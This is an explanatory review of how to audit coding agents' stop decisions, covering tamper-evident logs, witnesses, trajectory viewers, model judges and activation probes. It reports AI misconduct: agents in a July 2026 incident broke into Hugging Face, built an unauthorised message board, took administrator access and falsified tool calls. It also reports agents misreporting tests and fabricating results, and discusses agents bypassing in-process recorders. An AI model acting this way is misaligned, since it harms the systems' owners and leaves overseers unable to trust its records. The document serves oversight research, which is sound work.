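Somebody later changes "version A" to "version B" in entry 1, so that the test seems to cover the delivered code. A reader who recalculates the hash of entry 1 now gets, say, b3f6 instead of 7c41. If the editor replaces the stored hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 2, which still lists 7c41 as the previous hash. Updating entry 2 changes its hash, so entry 3 must be updated too, and so on through the log, until the last hash is no longer 52d8.

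### Why the operator's own copy proves little

The editor can make all those corrections in a moment because calculating a hash requires no secret, and every link in the new chain will match. The operator can also delete step 9, link step 12 directly to step 7, and recalculate the hashes. An outsider who sees only the rebuilt chain cannot detect either change.

A hash-chained log that only the operator has ever held can't prove to an outsider that it is complete or unaltered. Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record keeps hash-chained logs for AI agents. According to its project page, *halo-record*, a chain that the operator holds proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but not that the log is complete, since the operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain". When Kuan presented the package on Hacker News in July, in *Show HN*, readers asked why the operator couldn't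 also edit an entry and re-seal the chain. The operator could, and Kuan agreed that the protection depends on publishing hashes on a schedule.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, combines a hash chain with optional digital signatures. The signatures help to show who wrote an entry, but an operator who holds the signing key can still rebuild the chain and sign the new version.

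A hash chain is still useful inside a company. It reveals accidental damage and edits by anyone who can change one entry but can't replace the rest. Anyone who wrote down the old final hash can also detect a rebuilt log.

### What a witness adds, and what it misses

A witness is someone outside the operator's control who periodically stores two values, the number of records and the latest hash. For the parser run, the witness would store "3 records, 52d8". If the operator later deletes the edit at step 9, the count falls to two. If the operator replaces it with an invented entry, the count is still right but the final hash differs. The witness never receives the entries, so the operator doesn't have to share any source code.

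The witness can't reveal changes made to the log before it stores the first hash. A small fix may take an agent ten minutes, so if the witness stores a hash every hour, the operator could have most of an hour to rewrite the log of the whole run. The witness would then store a hash of the rewritten version. The same risk applies to entries added after each later hash, until the next one is stored. For stop decisions, it would make sense to send the hash as soon as the run ends.

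A witness also can't detect what the recorder never received. If the agent changes the parser in a way the recorder doesn't capture, the log has no entry for the change, and the count and hash still match the incomplete log. An operator could run the agent ten times and record only the run that went well.

Kuan says that if an operator withholds records, the missed checkpoint will be visible. This works if both sides have agreed on a schedule, but many coding agents run only when somebody has a task for them, so a missing checkpoint may mean that there was no work. Another developer in the discussion proposed that operators commit in advance to what they will deliver, so that people can notice if anything is missing. Kuan replied that this misses "the thing nobody put on the list", which is also a weakness of a list of required checks.

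Somebody also has to run the witness. Halo-record can store the two values in a file on the operator's own computer, which may reassure the operator but not a customer. One reader on Hacker News thought the main difficulty was the lack of a well-known host. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in arguing for one, but the argument holds whoever provides it.

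### Halo-record and Agent Flight Recorder

*Halo-record* (Help Net Security, August 2026) describes a package of about 5,300 lines of Python that an operator can attach to an agent with one line of code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) presents a research prototype for disputes between organizations that don't trust each other's servers.

| | halo-record | Agent Flight Recorder |
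|---|---|---|
| What it records | Tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, with hashed arguments and a redacted summary | The proposed action, policy checks, human approval, what ran, its effects, and the origin of the context, the agent's software and any delegated authority |
| Where the hashes go | An optional witness | A public blockchain |
| Measured overhead | None given on the project page | A median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
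| Assumed attacker | An operator who edits or omits its own records | Someone who takes over the agent's computer, or an operator who rewrites history in a dispute |

Agent Flight Recorder starts with an ordinary hash chain and then groups the entries into epochs, for example of 100 entries each. It hashes the entries of an epoch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree. With it, an auditor who has one entry and seven other hashes can confirm that the entry belongs to an epoch of 100, without seeing the other 99 entries. If M_t is the last remaining hash of epoch t, the recorder links the epochs with

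R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t-1))

where ‖ means that it joins the two strings. It then writes R_t to a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries no single party can easily change. If somebody deletes a whole epoch, the next one no longer fits.

The blockchain serves as the witness, so the two sides of a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They still need a copy of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain unnecessary for internal audits, where a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. A coworker investigating the parser run would be doing an internal audit.

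Protecting the log adds little time compared with a test suite that runs for seconds or minutes. Unprotected logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. With protection, about one event in a hundred took far longer than the rest, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed an epoch and the recorder had to prepare a signed transaction. At projected fees, storing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of these measurements come from simulated work. The only real coding runs were five SWE-agent transcripts with 38 events in total.

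Shorter epochs cost more but leave less time for tampering. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds. An epoch of ten shortens the window to ten seconds and costs $22.95 per 100,000 events. The parser run has only 12 steps and would not fill an epoch of 100, so its operator would have to close the epoch when the run ends.

The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain by itself exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. A coding agent's last entry often records the stop, so a plain chain leaves the end of the run least protected. The Merkle tree exposed the change to the last entry as well. Only the blockchain exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different readers.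 The researchers probably left the later hashes unchanged in this test, because the simple chain check would have missed every edit if they had recomputed those hashes.

Neither recorder would automatically capture everything an auditor needs to explain a stop. In Agent Flight Recorder, the code field identifies the agent's own software, so the difference between versions A and B of the parser would have to go under "effects". Halo-record connects to Claude Code through a hook that runs after each tool call. Claude Code normally stops by replying without a tool call, so this hook alone would probably record the last test but not the stop.

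Few operators seem to use such logs yet. Kuan told Help Net Security that his users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out. But he expects pressure from insurers and from standards such as AIUC-1, which he says now requires tamper-evident logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't require cryptographic protection.

### Who wrote the entry

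A hash chain proves only that nobody has changed a log entry since it was written, not that the entry is true. If the agent writes "40 passed" into the log without running the tests, the chain protects that entry just as it would a true one.

The reliability of a log entry therefore depends on which component wrote it. In TraceCoder, the harness takes output directly from the test program, so the model can't reword it. Agent Flight Recorder separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran, and it records the observable result instead of the agent's interpretation. Agents often misreport their own checks, so an auditor should rely on the harness's entry wherever it differs from the agent's account.

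The operating system can provide stronger evidence still. It can log every program that starts and every file that changes, including a source file that a test command rewrites without the harness detecting the change. It can also keep this log under an account that the agent has no permission to use.

The advantage disappears if the agent can interfere with the recorder. Halo-record runs inside the agent's process. Kuan chose this design because a program that monitors only the traffic between the agent and the model would miss file writes and database reads. But code running in the same process may be able to alter the recorder or bypass it. Agent Flight Recorder can protect entries made before an attacker takes control of the computer, but it can't guarantee that later ones are genuine.

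### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct the events from several incomplete sets of logs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline described the count more carefully. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to about 17,600 actions that the company was able to recover. The replay accompanying Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact figure as 17,613. The real number of actions could be higher, because the company retrieved only some of the agents' logs, from an outside server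 the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs.

Accounts of how long the incident lasted differ partly because they measure different things. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, just under four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Kuan's "five days" fits the number of calendar dates on which the actions occurred. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, which fits the period when the agents were exchanging messages, from 8 to 13 July, but not the attack itself.

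That period comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. METR is a research organization that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent parts of six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the entries. It first selected about 285 transcripts, and it provided a broader set after METR pointed out gaps.

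METR had no hash chain or witness, but it could estimate how complete the transcripts were because the messages on the board were a second record of the same events. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts and some seemed to end early, so they recorded only a little over 90% of that activity.

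Showing that nobody had changed the records was harder. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded, and considered it unlikely, though possible, that agents had materially altered the copy. If an outside witness had stored a hash of the board's contents on 13 July, the investigators could have checked the copy against it.

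Some entries were false when they were written. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A hash chain would have preserved these entries without any sign of a problem. An auditor could expose them only with a record the agent could not alter, such as the operating system's list of programs that ran.

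There was also so much material that people depended on AI to read it. Help Net Security calculates that one person would need twelve days without a break to read Hugging Face's reconstruction at one action per minute. After the safety filters of commercial models blocked its requests, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of days.

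METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent initially left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to accept much of the rest. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no specific case in which the model had misled the investigators, but could not rule it out.

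## Do inspection tools help people explain what an agent did?

The parser run has 12 steps, and a colleague could read a complete log of it in a few minutes. Most logs are much longer. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) found that 3,973 transcripts from SWE-agent and OpenHands averaged 35,664 lines each.

An agent may also stop wrongly because of a mistake it made much earlier in the run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents by hand, covering more than 63,000 steps. Failures typically began within the first few steps, mostly because the agent had a mistaken belief, and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. An agent that stops at step 90 with untested code may have wrongly concluded at step 4 that the tests couldn't run.

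An agent can produce correct code without working carefully. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis in which 10.7% of passing runs had flaws in their process, such as missing verification.

Most inspection tools make it easier to see the order in which an agent edited, tested and stopped. It is harder to find out why the agent in the parser run stopped without testing its last edit, because the transcript may not contain a reason.

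### Replaying a run step by step

Programmers use a debugger to pause a program and examine its state. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts this idea to coding agents. It shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and its tools. A model summarizes each message in one sentence, and the user can open the full text. AgentStepper also saves the repository as a commit after every tool call, so the user can see what each call changed, even if a shell command made the change.

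In the parser run, the user would see that no test followed the code change at step 9. They could then open the prompt the model received before step 12 and find that the latest test output in it came from step 7. This shows what information the model had, but not how the model used it.

AgentStepper can also pause a live run before or after any call to the model or a tool, and let the user edit the message. A user who suspects the agent didn't notice that the test result was old could add "this result is for version A" to the prompt and see whether the agent tests again. A single trial would be weak evidence, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

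### Drawing a run as a graph or timeline

Graphectory Viewer shows an agent's actions as nodes in a graph, coloured by phase, such as locating the problem, changing the code or validating the change. The phase depends on context, so a test run before an edit may count as locating the problem, while the same test run after the edit counts as validation. An average transcript becomes a graph of about 35 nodes and 50 connecting lines, and clicking a node opens the original step.

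For the parser run, the path would show that the agent ran no test between its last edit and the submission. But the viewer merges repeated actions into one node, so if the agent had run the same test command several times, the user would have to check the step numbers to find out when the agent last ran it.

*Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) presents a timeline that shows each interaction as a separate small rectangle, in order from left to right. Four further rows each highlight one type of action (searching, reading, writing or execution) and show everything else in grey. An untested last edit appears as a red rectangle in the writing row with nothing highlighted to its right in the execution row.

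The researchers found this pattern in real work. They gave the same agent the same bug in the photo program Immich ten times and compared two attempts with similar approaches. In one, the agent repeatedly ran tests after its edits, while in the other it made several edits and didn't test them.

Kawamoto and colleagues don't try to infer an agent's hidden intentions, but their comparison suggests a possible reason why only one agent tested its work. After its first edit, that agent took several steps before it ran a test, apparently because it had to work out how. It ran later tests immediately after its edits. The other agent may never have found a suitable test command, though the timelines can't confirm this.

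*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to represent how an agent's reasoning relates to what it observes. The tool divides each step into a thought, an action and a result, and a person labels the links between them with terms such as "informative", "misinterpretation" and "no influence". For example, if a test fails and the agent's next thought ignores the failure, the person would label that link "no influence".

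TraceView links a result only to the thought or action in the next step. In the parser run, the test result at step 7 and the report at step 11 are too far apart, so the graph can't directly show that the agent relied on an old result. The labels are also the reader's interpretation, and they take a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project with about 14,000 labelled pairs from 120 runs, where the initial annotation alone took months.

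### Steering a live run

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, an add-on for the coding agent OpenCode that lets a person inspect and redirect a run while the agent is working. It displays the agent's actions as a branching flow and marks failed ones in red. The user can go back to any earlier action and start a new branch with a different instruction, without losing the work before that point.

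In the parser run, the user could branch off after step 9 and tell the agent to run all 40 tests before reporting. The new branch would probably end with a tested version, which is what the operator wants. But it would only show that the agent tests its work when told to, not why it hadn't done so before. The red marking wouldn't help the user find the problem either, because a test that never ran isn't a failed action.

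*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name for people who supervise several long-running agents. The tool shows each agent's actions, terminal output and use of time, and the user can interrupt an agent by typing a message. An operator who saw an agent begin its report straight after an edit could ask it to test again, but they would have to be watching at that moment.

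AgentGUI therefore also has a manager, a model that can audit the work when the agent is idle. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the files, and either marks the session as solved or sends the agent back with comments. Unlike the `/goal` evaluator in Claude Code, the manager can look at files. In a trial with small local models, one audit raised a four-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the 15 required files existed, so the trial doesn't show that their contents were right.

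### What the user studies found

Four of the six tools have a user study that compares them with another way of reading runs.

| Tool | Participants | Compared with | Correct answers, without and with the tool | Time, without and with the tool | Perceived effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper | 12, in two groups | Raw logs | Understanding a run: 64% and 67%. Finding a bug: 2 of 12 and 6 of 10 attempts | Fixed limits of 25 and 12 minutes per task | Average frustration fell from 5.4 to 2.4 out of 7 |
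| Graphectory Viewer | 5, who used both | SWE-agent's command-line viewer | 8% and 84% | Nobody finished within 10 minutes without it; three did with it | Not measured |
| VibeTrace | 20, who used both | OpenCode's native logs | 76% and 95% | 99.7 and 44.0 seconds per question | Not measured |
| AgentGUI | 8, who used both | Hermes Dashboard | 80% and 93% | 145 and 90 seconds per question | Lower mental demand, effort and frustration |

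Hutter and Pradel recruited computer science students and doctoral candidates. In the first of three tasks, participants answered 14 questions about a run in which SWE-agent added part of a feature to a finance program, then repeated the same edit until the run ended. One question was whether the agent had completed its task. The scores of 64% and 67% are medians, although the paper's abstract calls them means. With only six people in each group, a gap of three points is little evidence of a real difference.

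In the other two tasks, the participants looked for a bug in the agent's harness. One bug prevented a code change from taking effect even though the tool reported success, and AgentStepper's saved versions made the missing change easy to spot.

Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant improvement on both bug tasks, but the significance is doubtful. On each task, three of five people found the bug with AgentStepper, compared with one of six without it. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large in the tool's favour would occur about 20% of the time even if the tool had no effect.

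VibeTrace has the most convincing comparison for coding work. Its 20 participants answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real coding sessions, five shown in VibeTrace and five in the native logs. A second version of the questionnaire swapped the formats so neither got the easier questions. But investigators have to come up with the cause themselves, which is harder than choosing it from a list. The participants also read finished excerpts, so the study didn't test steering an agent. Eight experts who used VibeTrace for whole tasks gave it a usability score of 85.9 out of 100, but they didn't compare it with another tool.

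The AgentGUI study used a similar design, but its runs involved training an image classifier and improving a prompt. Many of its questions were about facts that participants could look up, such as how long something took. One very low score, 50%, pulled down the average accuracy for the dashboard.

Graphectory Viewer's improvement from 8% to 84% looks the most impressive but is the least relevant to whether people can explain what an agent did. Participants had to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. A short script could find these runs without either viewer. Everyone also used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have improved their results with Graphectory Viewer.

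The TraceView study collected ratings from five researchers but did not measure their accuracy or speed. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for whether TraceView was more efficient than raw logs, while their ratings for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Agent ATO has no user study.

Small studies like these can detect large differences and expose design faults, but they can't rank the tools because each study used different runs, questions and comparison software. The studies also don't show whether the benefits carry over to other runs, since even the 20 people in the VibeTrace study saw only ten excerpts.

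### Models that read transcripts

An operator with thousands of transcripts can't inspect each one by hand. Tools like Docent and Inspect Scout use a model to search them for behaviour the user describes, such as "the agent edited code after its last test". The results are useful only if the model can find the relevant steps.

An early benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), suggested that models were poor at finding errors in records of agents' work. It contains 148 records of agents doing research and coding tasks, in which people marked 841 errors. Annotating each record took 110 minutes, according to Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL*. In May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

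In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores for locating errors. They work for Deepchecks, an evaluation company, and tested their own framework. Each percentage below is the share of steps flagged by the judge that people had also marked as errors.

| How GPT-5.4 read the record | Research tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
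| The whole record at once | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Step by step, with additional checks of the whole run | 82.3% | 86.0% |

The same model did far better when it judged each step separately, so the early failures don't show that models can't do this work. But the measure doesn't count errors the judge missed, so a judge could score well by flagging only a few obvious ones. Madvil and colleagues also found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. When a model sent a malformed request to a tool, the annotators sometimes marked the model's step as the error and sometimes the tool's.

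Judging steps separately could miss the problem in the parser run. The edit at step 9 may be reasonable, and "all 40 tests pass" is a fair description of the last test output. The mistake appears only when a judge considers steps 7, 9 and 12 together, so one of the whole-run checks would have to catch it.

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than finding any error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested this on failed SWE-Bench Pro runs, which averaged about 120 steps. Its best method identified the critical step 24.4% of the time, about seven percentage points more than asking a model directly. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of only 16% at identifying which steps were wrong in coding runs.

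GPT-4o did even worse on TRAIL in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), where it saw only each step's name, status and attributes. It never found the exact step and came within two steps of it in 18% of records. Always guessing the middle step would have found more.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may do better. Researchers can test this with the benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which includes 600 software engineering runs, 306 of which failed, and human-verified labels for the first mistake.

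### Checking a model's explanation

Good explanations can probably help people work out why an agent failed. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) gave 20 participants either raw records of failures or automatically generated explanations with diagrams and suggested fixes. Half of the participants had no technical background. Participants found the causes 2.8 times faster with the explanations and proposed correct fixes more often. The study was small and run by one independent researcher.

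A model can also flag the right step and explain it wrongly. In an example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent couldn't find two airflow measurements in a video, so it made them up. A judge gave the reasoning behind the final answer only 2 out of 5, but wrote that "the response correctly represents the CFM values" (the airflow figures). Another check in the same framework found that the agent had fabricated the answer. An operator who saw only the low score might assume that the judge had noticed the fabrication.

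An explanation is easier to check if the model divides it into separate claims and ties each one to a quotation and a step number. For the parser run, it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The last test ran on version A | Step 7: "40 passed", with the fingerprint of version A | Find the output and the fingerprint in the log |
| The agent then changed the code | Step 9: edit from A to B | Compare the saved versions |
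| The agent ran no further tests | No single quotation can show this | Search all the commands after step 9, including the agent's own scripts |
| The agent assumed that the old result still applied | Only the agent's written reasoning could directly support this | If it contains no such statement, treat the claim as a guess and test it by rerunning the agent from step 9 |

A program can confirm that a quotation appears at the stated step. A person should still read the surrounding steps, because a correct quotation can mislead, as when "exit code 0" came from `tail` instead of the tests. A detector such as FaithDetector, which compares an agent's claims with its transcript, could do some of this checking, but it would also make mistakes.

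Even if the agent wrote "the tests already pass, so I can submit", that might not be the real reason it stopped. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) applies fixed rules to find recurring problems in transcripts, and rightly doesn't claim to explain exactly why a particular run failed. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses models to write whole reports about runs, and acknowledges that the quality of the reports depends on the underlying model, particularly for complex coding tasks.

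### An experiment on stop decisions

None of these studies reports a separate result for how well people explain why an agent stopped. The closest are AgentStepper's question about whether the agent completed its task and Agent ATO's comparison of tested and untested edits.

Such an experiment needs correct answers to score against, and the transcript alone can't supply them. Researchers could instead save the run shortly before the stop, restart the agent many times from that point, and change one thing in its history. The effect of the change would be

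effect = P(stops without testing | original history) − P(stops without testing | changed history)

Suppose the parser run is restarted 100 times from just after step 9, and 80 of those runs end without another test. With a reminder added to the history that the old result applies only to version A, only 30 of 100 do. The reminder lowers the rate by 50 percentage points, so its absence is a large part of the explanation. If adding a message that the agent has plenty of budget left makes no difference, concern about running out probably wasn't the reason.

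Participants would then examine both justified and unjustified stops, using a raw log, an inspection tool or a short summary like the six-line one for the parser run. They would say who ended the run, which version of the code the last test covered, and which of several changes would have led the agent to test again. The researchers could score the last answer against the measured effects of those changes. They should also record time, effort and confidence, because a clear diagram might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

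The study would need to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 76% to 86% correct at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.10² ≈ 237

answers for each way of viewing a run, if the answers were independent. The VibeTrace study had 100. The researchers would also need to use many more than ten runs, because people's answers about the same run tend to be right or wrong together.

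## Can a model's internal states show why it stopped?

The transcript of the parser run shows what happened before the model called the submit tool, but not why the model called it. The model may have treated the old test result as current, or it may tend to submit once it has written a report, whatever the tests showed, and the transcript would be the same in either case.

A language model calculates long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces each word. Researchers call the list at one layer and one position in the text a hidden state, and the numbers in it activations. Anyone who can record the activations can look for information that isn't in the model's text. They can also change the activations to see whether the model acts differently.

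### How a linear probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one for the property "the last test result applies to the current code", a researcher would collect many hidden states, label each one yes or no, and fit

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each number in the hidden state times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z = w·h + b into a probability, so a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

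Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hidden state with the property a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0.75 means the probe ranks three out of four such pairs correctly, not that it classifies 75% of individual cases correctly.

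Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that a hidden state contains information about a property, not that the model uses it. That information may have no effect on the model's next action.

A probe may also detect something trivial. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden state just before an agent's next action to predict whether its history needed compressing. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.831. A baseline that used only the length of the history and the number of turns reached 0.751, so most of the probe's performance was possible without looking inside the model. The researchers describe their claims as predictive, not causal.

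### When the record says success and the screen shows failure

The parser run ended on a record that no longer matched the code. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict in agents that don't write code. They tested decision models, which choose quickly among fixed options such as "stop" and "continue" without writing text. The agent gives such a model the goal, a record of the agent's past actions and the latest observation. The tasks were operating an Android phone, doing chores in a text-based household game (ALFWorld) and buying products in a simulated shop (WebShop).

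The researchers prepared five versions of each of 1,235 decision points. In two versions of one decision point, for example, the agent has turned on the Wi-Fi according to the record, but the screen shows it on in one version and off in the other. For all four models tested on every kind of task, changing the record affected the decision more, on average, than changing the observation. When a step had failed but was falsely described as successful, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53 to 100% of cases.

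The hidden states of the three open models contained more information about whether a task had succeeded than their decisions reflected. On phone tasks, when successful and failed states included the same statement claiming success, the models' own decision scores separated them with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. Linear probes on the hidden states reached 0.74 to 0.79 on apps excluded from the probes' training data, an improvement of 0.16 to 0.24.

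In ALFWorld and WebShop, the probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier given only the input text, because failures there leave obvious traces such as the message "Nothing happens." The phone results are more informative because the text classifier scored 0.59 across all the phone states, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80.

### Copying a hidden state from one run to another

To find out what affects a decision, researchers can change a hidden state and watch the output, a method called activation patching. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a decision model on one version of a decision point, replaced the hidden state at a single layer with the one from a paired version, and let the model finish its calculation. They measured how far this moved the decision towards the paired version:

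share restored = (L_patched − L_original) / (L_paired − L_original)

where L is the logarithm of the probability of stopping. Suppose L is −0.2 when the record contains a false success statement and −1.2 when it doesn't. If patching one layer moves L from −0.2 to −0.8, it restores 60% of the difference.

In a model with 32 layers, patching before layer 16 had no effect. On phones, patching at layer 24 restored 60% of the effect of the observation but only 25% of the effect of the success statement. In ALFWorld, the figures were 72% and 21%. By layer 30, the figures for the success statement had risen to 62% on phones and 46% in ALFWorld. Information from the observation therefore reached the point of decision first, and the influence of the success statement grew in the last layers.

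This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the hidden state and the decision changed. But the result is an average over about 100 decision points for each kind of task. It also covers only the position where the model produces its answer, and the record's influence had spread to other positions. When the researchers removed the record's words from the last layers, the decision stayed the same.

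### A gate on a middle layer

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the probe to build a gate called EVIGATE. When the decision model proposes to stop, proceed or buy, the gate reads a middle layer and estimates the probability that the last step worked. If the estimate is below a threshold, the gate blocks the proposal and the agent takes the best remaining option. This adds at most 2% to the response time.

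They tested the gate in live agents while making 30 to 40% of important actions fail silently. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Random vetoes at about the same rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Asking the decision model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| EVIGATE | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

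The gate helped in all three settings, but in ALFWorld its lead over random vetoes was small enough to be due to chance. Asking the decision model a second question worked as well as the gate in two of the three. The gate needed a few hundred labelled examples from the agent it was used on. When the researchers trained it on their prepared examples instead, it vetoed 95% of purchases in WebShop, and the agent completed only 2.5% of its tasks.

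A coding agent could have a similar gate on its submit tool. But in the parser run, the harness could find the problem more reliably by comparing the fingerprints of versions A and B. A probe would be more useful for a defect that no available check covers, such as a crash on empty input that none of the 40 tests would catch.

### What a coding agent's hidden states reveal about its code

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) looked for this kind of information in 22,714 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. After every edit, they saved the program and tested it for four properties: whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke a test that had passed before. They then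 trained probes to read these properties from the models' hidden states.

The probes detected fully correct code with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and a drop in the number of failing tests with an AUROC of up to 0.84. Both figures are for the Qwen model, and Laguna-XS.2 scored about 0.10 lower. Whether the program parsed was hard to detect on SWE-bench Verified, where over 92% of versions parsed, but the probes reached an AUROC of 0.78 on SWE-bench Pro.

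Silva and colleagues used two main controls. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probes' scores fell to 0.50, so the classifier could not produce the original scores by itself. They also kept all runs of the same task together, in either the training set or the test set. Probes for the two kinds of correctness that were trained on one benchmark still scored 0.63 to 0.78 on the other without retraining.

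The researchers then trained separate probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later. These are the approximate results for full correctness with Laguna-XS.2:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Up to 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about edits the agent has not yet made, up to about 25 steps ahead. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they contain information about the current code. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had two edits in 52 steps, so the program may often be unchanged 25 steps later.

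These results don't show whether the agents use this information when they decide to stop. Cim and colleagues found that some models, including Laguna-XS.2, kept working for a median of more than 50 steps after their first correct patch. One possible explanation is that Laguna-XS.2's hidden states register a correct patch, but this has little influence on when it stops. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research in which models encode whether an answer is correct but don't reliably use this to check themselves early, so they reason for longer than they need to. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't establish a cause. Establishing one, they write, would require pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction and measuring how the agent's edits change.

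Some researchers have tried this kind of intervention, which is called steering. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary gains in simulated environments from steering an agent built on the old model Llama-2-7B towards its "success" direction. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) reports that a steering method called TACT improved results on coding benchmarks by 2 to 7% compared with no steering. The better scores show that steering changed what the agents did, but not whether it changed when they stopped.

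### A probe that only recognizes a hard task

A probe can seem to predict that a run will fail when it has only detected that the task is difficult. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from the web framework Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that uses no information about the individual run, only the task's failure rate, gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9.

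To calculate AUROC, we compare each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81, because the failed run has the higher score |
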